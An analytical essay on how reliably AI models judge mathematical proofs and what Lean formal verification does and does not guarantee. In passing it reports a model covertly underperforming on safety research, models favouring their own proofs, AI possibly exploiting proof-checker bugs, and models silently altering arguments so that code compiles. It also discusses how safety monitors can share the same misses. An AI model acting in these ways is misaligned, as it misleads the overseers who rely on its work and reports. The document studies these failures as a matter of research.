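Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, had experts mark AI solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, then tried using models as markers instead, giving them a marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of marking. The experts gave solutions by OpenAI's o3-mini an average of 0.9 points out of 42, while o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5. The marks from a newer model, o4-mini, were closer to the experts' marks, but it favoured solutions written by OpenAI's models.

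Better models soon closed most of this gap for pass-or-fail verdicts. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges marked more than 5,000 AI-written proofs, mostly of school competition problems. Two judges marking the same proof agreed 90.4 per cent of the time. On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3 per cent of the time in a single run, and 90.8 per cent when its answer was the majority verdict of five runs.

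A single accuracy figure does not show which mistakes a checker makes. Only 36 per cent of the proofs in that test set were correct, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored 64 per cent. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the two kinds of mistake, accepting wrong steps and rejecting correct ones, separately. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 AI-written solutions to recent olympiad problems. GPT-5 caught 79 per cent of the wrong steps and accepted 94 per cent of the correct ones. Weak checkers mostly fail by approving nearly everything. The older GPT-4.1, for example, accepted 98 per cent of the correct steps but caught only 14 per cent of the wrong ones.

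In one solution, a model claimed that two polynomials were identical after showing only that they were equal at one point. This is not enough, since *x* and *x*², for example, are equal at 1 but are different polynomials. The mathematicians rejected the step, but a fairly strong open model accepted it.

When GPT-5 judged whole solutions, it rejected 148 of the 158 flawed ones and 6 of the 42 correct ones. When Pandit and colleagues asked it to name the first wrong step, it did so correctly for only 99 of the 158 flawed solutions. A checker can therefore reject a bad proof without having found what is wrong with it, and an author who relies on its report may try to fix a step that did not cause the problem.

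Models can also fail to notice that the theorem itself is false. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test based on university mathematics, asked solvers to prove a false statement in algebra. Human markers gave the supposed proofs zero, but AI judges gave them credit. On another question, some solvers correctly used a counterexample to show that half of the statement was false, and AI judges took marks off for not proving it.

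Giving partial credit is harder than passing or failing a proof. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares models' marks with experts' marks on 48 solutions to olympiad problems, in which the experts had planted errors. Each solution was marked out of 7. Agreement was measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, with a three-mark difference counting nine times as heavily as a one-mark difference. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. Models given a correct solution and the marking scheme scored below 0.70, and without them the best model scored 0.53. The 0.53 figure probably understates how well the models found errors, because a model may notice an error without knowing how many marks to deduct.

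New research has no marking scheme, so the most relevant tests use research papers. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) collected 100 papers whose authors had later disclosed a total of 109 mistakes. A small model, GPT-5.4 mini, read each paper eight times, and all eight runs combined missed about 40 per cent of the known mistakes. The model also raised several other objections per paper, but nobody knows how many were false, because the authors may not have found or announced every mistake.

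In another experiment, Barkallah and colleagues used 16 AI-written proofs from the second round of the First Proof challenge. Referees had identified 24 errors in them. The stronger GPT-5.5 found 54 per cent of these errors when it read each proof as written. It found 66 per cent when it first rewrote each proof as modules, each with its own assumptions, argument and conclusion, and then checked them one at a time.

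One olympiad solution shows how rewriting a proof can help a checker find mistakes. An early result established that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used this result as if it meant that all nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. The rewritten version put the early result next to the argument that misused it, and the checker caught the mistake.

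The table lists the results that separate missed errors from false alarms. The last column gives either the share of correct work that the model rejected or the share of the model's objections that the referees had not made.

| Material | Checker | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad solutions, single steps | GPT-4.1 | 86% of wrong steps | 2% of correct steps |
| Olympiad solutions, single steps | GPT-5 | 21% of wrong steps | 6% of correct steps |
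| Olympiad solutions, pass or fail | GPT-5 | 6% of flawed solutions | 14% of correct solutions |
| Research papers | GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs | About 40% of known errors | Unknown |
| First Proof, read as written | GPT-5.5 | 46% of referees' errors | 24% of objections |
| First Proof, read in modules | GPT-5.5 | 34% of referees' errors | 23% of objections |

The First Proof figures are rough because 24 errors are too few for precise percentages, and because Barkallah and colleagues kept only proofs on which the referees agreed, which left out the most disputable cases. Models released since then may do better. Still, a checker that misses a third of the errors cannot certify a paper, though it can be very useful to an author or referee who wants to find some of them.

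### Five mistakes in a few dozen papers

In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026), a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, describes having AI check a few dozen published papers in areas he follows. The AI flagged mistakes in five. He examined each one and confirmed that all five were real. Some were counterexamples to published theorems.

One of the papers was his own, and he had long wondered about a subtle calculation in its last section. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol reported that the proof of Theorem 17 misdescribed some of the objects involved, although the theorem still seemed to hold. His co-author had found the same problem a few months earlier.

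These results do not give an error rate for published mathematics. Castillo-Ramirez did not choose the papers at random, and he had doubts about at least one of them beforehand. He says he does not know how many mistakes the AI missed. Suppose there were 36 papers. If the AI caught every mistake, 5 of them were flawed (14 per cent), but if it flagged only a third of the flawed papers, 15 were (42 per cent).

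Five correct flags also do not show that the AI never raises false alarms. Even if only 60 per cent of its flags were correct in general, five in a row would be correct about 8 per cent of the time.

The better argument for such checks is that they take readers very little time. Castillo-Ramirez points out that if someone shows him why a lemma fails for *n* = 2, he can confirm it in minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. He suggests that journals offer an AI check at submission and have referees examine any concrete objections. That seems sensible as long as editors and referees don't treat a report with no objections as a reason to read less carefully.

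### Many readers or one reader repeated?

A developer can run a model a thousand times for less than a specialist's fee but, as with human readers, repetition helps only if the runs miss different flaws. If each of DeepSeek's 64 checks had an independent 5 per cent chance of detecting a flaw, all 64 would miss it only about 4 per cent of the time, but no number of checks would reveal a flaw that the model cannot recognise.

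Taking a majority vote among several runs of a model adds little. Pandit and colleagues found that votes among 4 to 16 quick runs of a small model were almost no better than one run. Letting the same model think for longer raised its score from about 60 to 71 on a scale that combines wrong steps caught and correct steps accepted. Ospanov and colleagues found that a vote among 16 runs improved agreement with the experts by about 5 per cent, but they had set the models to vary little between runs, which limited what a vote could add.

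A vote is a poor test of whether the runs notice different things. When one reader of Deolalikar's manuscript found a problem, others checked it. Combining every run's objections, as Barkallah and colleagues did, is closer to this than voting is. On the olympiad solutions and the 100 papers, extra runs found more errors but also produced more false alarms. On the First Proof proofs, extra runs that read the text as written found almost nothing new. Extra runs on the modules raised the share of errors found from 66 to 71 per cent, a smaller gain than the modules themselves had given.

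*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) explains why repeated checks by the same model stop finding new errors. Early runs catch the errors that the model detects easily, so later runs face mostly those it tends to miss. The problem is worse when a model checks its own work. The paper cites a study of 14 open models, which on average missed 64.5 per cent of their own errors but caught the same errors when they came from elsewhere. Dekoninck and colleagues saw a similar pattern in three of the four models they compared. OpenAI's o3, for example, judged 77 per cent of its own proofs correctly and between 85 and 88 per cent of the other models' proofs.

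Using different models helps, but less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. On this scale, 0 means that one judge's errors say nothing about another's, and 1 means that the judges always err together. A standard formula for how many independent judges *n* correlated ones are worth is

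*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the average correlation. For ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, this gives about 3.5, the figure Hossain and colleagues report. A hundred such judges would be worth fewer than five.

Researchers found that errors were even more strongly correlated among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had found the same tendency in multiple-choice tests, where models often chose the same wrong answer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of models did worse than its best member because weaker judges that tended to make the same mistakes outvoted it. These studies concern other kinds of judgement, so models' errors in checking proofs could be more or less correlated.

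Even when several AI models all accept a proof, considerable doubt remains. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave three cheap models 1,000 olympiad solutions to judge, with a correct proof and a marking scheme for each. Human markers had failed about one in seven of the solutions that all three models passed.

Shared errors also matter in training. DeepSeek's method compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces the better ones. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports that a verifier's errors on such a group tend to occur together, perhaps partly because some problems are harder to judge than others. If the verifier is wrong about the whole group, the model learns nothing useful from the comparison. The paper argues that adding more verifiers to a vote does not solve this.

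On this evidence, running one model many times is much more like having one reader reread the text than like consulting many partial experts. Using several models is like using a few readers with much the same education. Changing how the model reads seems to help more. Ospanov and colleagues had a model write a case for each possible mark and then repeatedly judge which case was fairest. With 16 rounds of this, Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts rose to 0.63, compared with 0.46 for the best majority vote of 16 ordinary runs. In the software inspection experiments, too, varying the method helped more than mixing students from different departments. A developer who can run 64 checks should therefore probably divide them among checking modules, searching for counterexamples and checking cited theorems, rather than ask the same question 64 times.

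### Judging research that has no proof

All these methods benefit because people can usually confirm a flaw in a proof once someone has pointed it out. Much of the work that AI developers want to automate lacks this advantage. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

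The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs, where guessing would give 50. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with them on 77 per cent. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the best models at practical tasks, scored near chance. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) reports a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

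Each of the original scores is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way because there were so few pairs, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models used little computation and could not search the web. More effort might raise the scores of both the researchers and the models, but it would not provide an independent way to find out who was right. Before their discussions, the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues only 53 per cent of the time, and even the final labels are opinions about research that nobody has carried out. A meta-verifier like DeepSeek's can check a proof for a missing case, but there is no comparable way to confirm that a proposal is unpromising.

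A developer also cannot assume that a model is doing its best. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so.

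## Formal verification: what a proof assistant checks and what people must still check

A developer who can't be sure that a model is doing its best can ask it to write the proof in Lean. A separate program then checks every step, so it no longer matters how the model found the proof or whether it was trying to mislead anyone. People still have to decide whether the theorem that the program checked is the one they wanted.

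### How Lean accepts or rejects a proof

This line is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem detach (P Q : Prop) (p : P) (h : P → Q) : Q := h p
```

The statement is everything before the `:=`. P and Q can be any two propositions, such as "this number is divisible by 4" and "this number is even". The theorem assumes a proof of P, called *p*, and a proof that P implies Q, called *h*. The conclusion, Q, comes after the statement's last colon.

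Lean treats a proof that P implies Q as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. If `h` is a proof that P implies Q and `p` is a proof of P, then `h p` is a proof of Q. Lean would reject `p h`, because `p` is not a function.

Nesterov (2026) recalls in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that about a century ago David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of axioms and logical steps. Users of the proof assistant Lean don't write out every step. They type short commands and other parts of the software search for the details, or an AI model writes all the code. Neither the search software nor the AI model has to be reliable, because a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof.

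Authors can also write `sorry` in place of a proof they haven't finished. Lean then accepts the statement provisionally, with a warning, so other people can start using it.

### A statement can compile and still be wrong

The kernel can't tell whether a statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

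```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Lean compiles the statement that, for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is not equal to *cⁿ*. But the statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reproduces the version that Anthropic's model proved, which adds the condition that *a*, *b* and *c* are greater than zero.

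Buzzard's mistake would come to light quickly, because nobody could prove the false statement. Stating something too weak is more dangerous. Suppose a slip in another definition required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3. No number satisfies both conditions, so the statement would make no claim about any number, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of it. For this reason, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if an AI model writes all the proofs.

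### Dividing the work among people who need not trust one another

Proof assistants remove several problems that arise when people split an argument written in ordinary prose. Organisers usually start with a blueprint, a detailed plan that divides the proof into lemmas and records which ones depend on which. They write a Lean statement for each lemma, with `sorry` as a placeholder for the proof. A contributor picks one lemma and proves it, using the others as stated.

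Lean checks that the parts of a proof fit together. If one lemma requires a number greater than zero and a contributor has shown only that the number is not negative, the code won't compile. Circular arguments fail too, because a theorem can use only results that come before it. A contributor therefore doesn't have to understand the whole proof, and the organisers don't have to judge whether the contributor is competent.

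The Flyspeck project produced the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture after referees had failed to certify the original proof. The project took about 20 work-years and about 500,000 lines of code, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). The paper reporting the result had 22 authors.

Peter Scholze, one of Mochizuki's critics, proposed the Liquid Tensor Experiment on December 5, 2020, because he wanted to be sure one of his own proofs was correct. Johan Commelin led the project, which finished on July 14, 2022, and Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, names about twenty participants. In late 2023 Terence Tao, Timothy Gowers and two colleagues proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which is about sets of numbers whose members have unusually few different sums. Tao then organised about twenty people around a blueprint,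 and they finished a Lean proof in about three weeks. Most of the difference in time comes from how hard the mathematics was and how much of it was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, so we can't tell from these projects how much time a blueprint saves.

### From work-years to days

AI models now do most of the work of formalizing proofs. Hales lists several projects from 2026, including one in which the company Math Inc. formalized a theorem about packing spheres in 24 dimensions. Its system generated about 500,000 lines of code, later pruned to about 200,000.

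The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was far larger. Anthropic counts 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. Hales reports that the work took 11 days. By comparison, Mathlib contains about 2.5 million lines, and more than 700 people have built it since 2017. Anthropic's system divided the work much as a human project would. It posted each theorem statement as a "card" in a shared graph of dependencies and added a proof once the system had accepted it.

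Readers can check the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a minute, but some theorems are much harder to state. The AI company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups. A group describes a set of symmetries, and simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem says that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. Mathlib does not yet define most of the sporadic groups, so Axiom's statement relies on an AI-generated library. The file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of that library, about 5,600 of which hold the definitions a reader would have to check. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

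He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. That evidence is stronger against some mistakes than others. If a definition meant for one sporadic group actually described a different group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and no correct proof of it could exist. But if the definition of an infinite family were loose enough to let in extra groups, the statement would still be true, and perhaps easier to prove. Human checkers should therefore look hardest for definitions that include too much.

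A good project keeps the part that people must check short. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) describes a project that puts its main theorems, and every definition they need, in one file of 170 lines. The whole project is more than a hundred times as long. About a quarter of those lines will soon move to Mathlib, whose reviewers will examine them again.

### Buzzard's four questions

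The volunteers who checked the Riemann proof used Buzzard's four questions as a guide: is the formal statement right, does the code compile, does it prove that statement, and does it exploit a bug in Lean? OpenAI's October release shows why the first question matters.

About 290 of the OpenAI results came with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the code for around 38 of them (13 per cent) does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete. Still, a reader who sees only that a paper comes with Lean code could easily assume that Lean has checked its main result.

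When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines of code, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also recommends running AI-generated code in a sandbox, because in theory it could delete a user's files.

Old code can also stop compiling. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an internal audit that applied the four questions to the 26 Lean files of a website written by AI models. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. Thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. AI agents compared the statements with the files, so they may have missed other overclaims.

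For the third question, Lean users have a tool called comparator, whose setup instructions are on Reservoir, Lean's package index. People write a "challenge" file with the theorem they want, and the author supplies a "solution" file with the proof. Comparator checks that the theorem is the same in both files and that the proof uses only axioms on an approved list, usually Lean's three standard ones. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so an author who could add 0 = 1 as an axiom could prove anything.

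### A false proof that two checkers accepted

The fourth question became urgent in the summer of 2026. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, made with the help of AI. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

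de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. Leonardo de Moura created Lean. The bug concerned definitions that refer to themselves inside another structure, such as a tree defined as a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates such a definition into a simpler one. If the definition had a parameter that none of its parts used, the parameter disappeared during this translation before the kernel had checked it, so an author could hide an invalid expression there. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The developers produced a fix an hour later.

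Nanoda did check the place that Lean's kernel skipped, but the old version of nanoda accepted the invalid expression because of an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed only the week before. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its programmer had copied the relevant part of the design.

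Two proof checkers with unrelated bugs would very rarely both accept an ordinary author's mistake. But someone who constructs a proof to fool them can look for an expression that both wrongly accept. Independent human readers have the same limitation.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, doubted in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that extra checkers were worth the trouble. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel missed, and he compared the practice to towing a spare car everywhere and then finding that it doesn't work either. Two days later, de Moura reported evidence against his view. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for more bugs, and nanoda caught every one he found.

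Only code that bypasses Lean's usual front end and sends material straight to the kernel could reach any of these bugs, so they were unlikely to affect an honest author. An AI system rewarded for getting proofs accepted might have a reason to look for them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being explicitly asked. But AI models have become very good at finding such bugs. The Lean (2026) release notes credit GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to find another, which the developers fixed on July 22.

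Con-leche is a new checker for Lean with a formal proof that everything it accepts is consistent, as long as set theory is. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean has shipped with con-leche and three other extra kernels since October, and that one command runs them all. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

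A little circularity remains, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. This could cause harm only if that proof relied on an undiscovered bug in the official kernel and con-leche also had a bug that a false proof could exploit. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also have a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the checker into another language with a different compiler, and proved that the translation follows the same procedure. With these precautions, a mistake in the statement is now much more likely to cause trouble than a mistake in the kernel.

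### When the paper and the code give different proofs

Even if the kernel is sound and the formal statement is right, the accompanying paper may contain errors. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. The model's Lean code used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and compiled, so Lean confirmed the theorem even though the written proof was still wrong.

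OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations is a much larger case. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the paper is 166 pages long, and that finding the argument took 88 hours and formalizing and verifying it took another 17. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the paper with the Lean code and found two discrepancies.

One is Lemma 8.6, which bounds the size of an equation's solution in terms of a given function *F*. In the paper, controlling *m* derivatives of the solution requires *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires *m* + 5, so it is weaker. Both proofs split *F* into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers, and must show that the waves' contributions have a finite sum. With four extra derivatives, a wave whose pair lies at distance *r* from zero contributes about 1/*r*³. The number of pairs near that distance is roughly proportional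 to *r*, so together they contribute about 1/*r*², which has a finite sum over all distances. The Lean proof uses a fifth extra derivative to make each wave's contribution shrink like 1/*r*⁴, which is faster than necessary. The paper's stronger lemma therefore looks correct if an earlier bound it uses is correct, but Lean has not checked the lemma.

The other difference is in a bound on the fluid's pressure. The Lean version contains a quantity that the paper's version does not, and it is proved differently, partly to avoid a published theorem that the paper cites.

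Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem of OpenAI's paper, but argue that an AI told to make code compile has no reason to preserve the original argument. If a step in the paper is false, the AI has to replace it to succeed, and may not tell anyone. They do not say that the paper is wrong, but they conclude that it still needs ordinary refereeing.

They also prove that resolving every possible ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem. No computer can solve that problem in general, which would mean deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that ordinary papers are hard to translate, and a human author can usually explain what an ambiguous sentence means.

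A reader who only needs the theorem can ignore a mismatch, but one who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in another proof can't rely on the Lean code for the stronger version. A developer who trained a model to write good explanations by rewarding each one whose accompanying Lean code compiled would sometimes reward a false explanation.

Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also differs from the papers it follows. Some of its intermediate results cover only the special curves that the proof needs, and others use different definitions. Asher had AI agents compare the formal proof with the papers, with a second agent checking the first one's report, and found no difference that was an error in the papers or the code.

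The evidence for a theorem, its formal statement and the accompanying text can therefore differ in strength:

| Case | Has Lean accepted a proof? | Does the formal statement match the intended theorem? | Does Lean's check cover the written argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzard's mis-stated Fermat | No, and none is possible | No; it allows zero | There is none |
| Fermat (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes; a few lines | Partly; some intermediate results differ |
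| Finite simple groups (Axiom) | Yes | Probably; about 5,600 lines of definitions | No comparison known |
| Lech's conjecture (OpenAI) | Yes, of a corollary | No; the main theorem is missing | Not the main result |
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes | Not fully; at least two estimates differ |

### The challenge to OpenAI's Connes result

Connes's rigidity conjecture concerns infinite groups that satisfy two technical conditions, known as ICC and property (T). Every such group gives rise to an algebra of operators, and Alain Connes conjectured that the algebra determines the group. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced a counterexample consisting of infinitely many different groups that all have the same algebra. The counterexample is valid only if these groups meet both conditions, and a critic, Nielsen, disputes that they do.

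Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, describes OpenAI's groups as meeting both conditions and gives a separate counterexample. If Zhou's proof is correct, the conjecture is false even if Nielsen is right about OpenAI's groups. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formalized mathematics, lists a conditional formalization of Zhou's counterexample, which assumes some results without proving them. People still have to check those results another way.

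OpenAI's model had also formalized the company's August results in Lean. Critics could therefore start by checking the formal statement instead of the whole proof. If the statement includes both conditions and defines them correctly, and the code passes Buzzard's other tests, then the groups do meet the conditions, and Nielsen's objection could apply only to how the paper describes them. If the statement leaves out a condition or defines it too loosely, the Lean proof does not resolve his objection.

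### Tools for comparing papers with code

Several groups are building software to find mismatches between papers and their formalizations. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) introduces LeanTrail, which goes through a paper's definitions, lemmas and theorems and looks for the Lean version of each. It separates the question of whether Lean has proved an item from the question of whether the Lean statement matches the paper. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes an audit for a large AI formalization. The audit labels a statement "unfaithful" if, for example, it adds assumptions the paper does not make or proves a weaker conclusion.

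*PaperFormalizer* (2026) lets researchers check formal versions of their own papers, since they know what they meant to say. It links each assumption in a Lean theorem to the matching phrase in the paper and marks any assumption that the paper leaves unstated. The author can then check the statement without reading the Lean proof. In a paper on neural causal models, the system proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired, neither of them a main result. Relying on the author works less well when the author is an AI system whose honesty is in doubt.

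Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich developed HumanLean to make formal proofs easier for people to read. Cole (2026) reports in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* that the group built it after finding mismatches between papers and their formal code in work from OpenAI and Axiom and in 29 other AI-assisted proofs. Some code did not correctly state the paper's main theorem, and some used a different method from the paper's. The group then used HumanLean to formalize nine papers, and human reviewers found no mismatches. This is encouraging, but nine papers is a small sample. If the tool produced a mismatch in a quarter of all papers, there would still be about an 8 per cent chance of seeing none in nine.

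De Moura told Cole that mistakes in stating problems are serious, but that he worries less about differences in how a proof is argued. That ranking is right for anyone who only wants to know which theorems are true. He also questioned whether another AI tool is the solution. Such tools are still useful if they help people find the few lines most likely to be wrong, as long as people still read the statement when a tool reports no errors.

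### Believing a theorem without understanding it

Mathematicians can't personally verify every result they use. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) notes that they tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust. A formal proof in Lean lets them use a stranger's theorem with equal confidence.

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this an appeal to authority. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he argues that he does not know OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. Mathematicians sharpen their intuition by trying to refute a claim and seeing why they fail, and they get none of that practice from learning that Lean has verified a proof. This is a good reason to keep reading proofs but a weaker reason to doubt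 the results, because anyone with a large enough computer can rerun Lean's check, which is not possible with a referee's judgement.

In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 paper on the social process of proof, call OpenAI's October release industrial pollution and argue that people will not have enough attention to keep separating good results from noise. That fear is reasonable for papers without Lean proofs. When papers do have them, people can first read the statement and run the checks, then decide which proofs are worth understanding.

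### Arguments with no formal statement

DeMillo and Lipton also list specification among the fatal weaknesses of automated proof. Mathematicians can usually write down exactly what a theorem says, even if it takes thousands of lines. But much of what AI developers want to check can't be stated exactly. For example, nobody can write a Lean definition of a promising research proposal or a fair reading of a contract.

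Part of such an argument may still be formal. For the client who wants to know whether a contract could cost them more than a million dollars, a model could prove in Lean that the total stays below a million if clause 190 covers only direct costs and clause 240 caps each claim. Lean would catch a mistake in the arithmetic or a forgotten case. A lawyer would still have to judge whether a court would read clause 190 as covering only direct costs.

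Safety arguments have the same structure. Suppose a developer runs three monitors on an AI system, each of which misses 1 per cent of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, all three will miss one harmful action in a million, and Lean can verify that calculation. If they all miss the same actions, the figure is one in a hundred. Lean cannot determine which case applies, because that depends on how the monitors behave.

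To write the argument formally, the developer would at least have to state independence as an assumption, which a specialist could then question. But the proof would still compile if the assumption were false.
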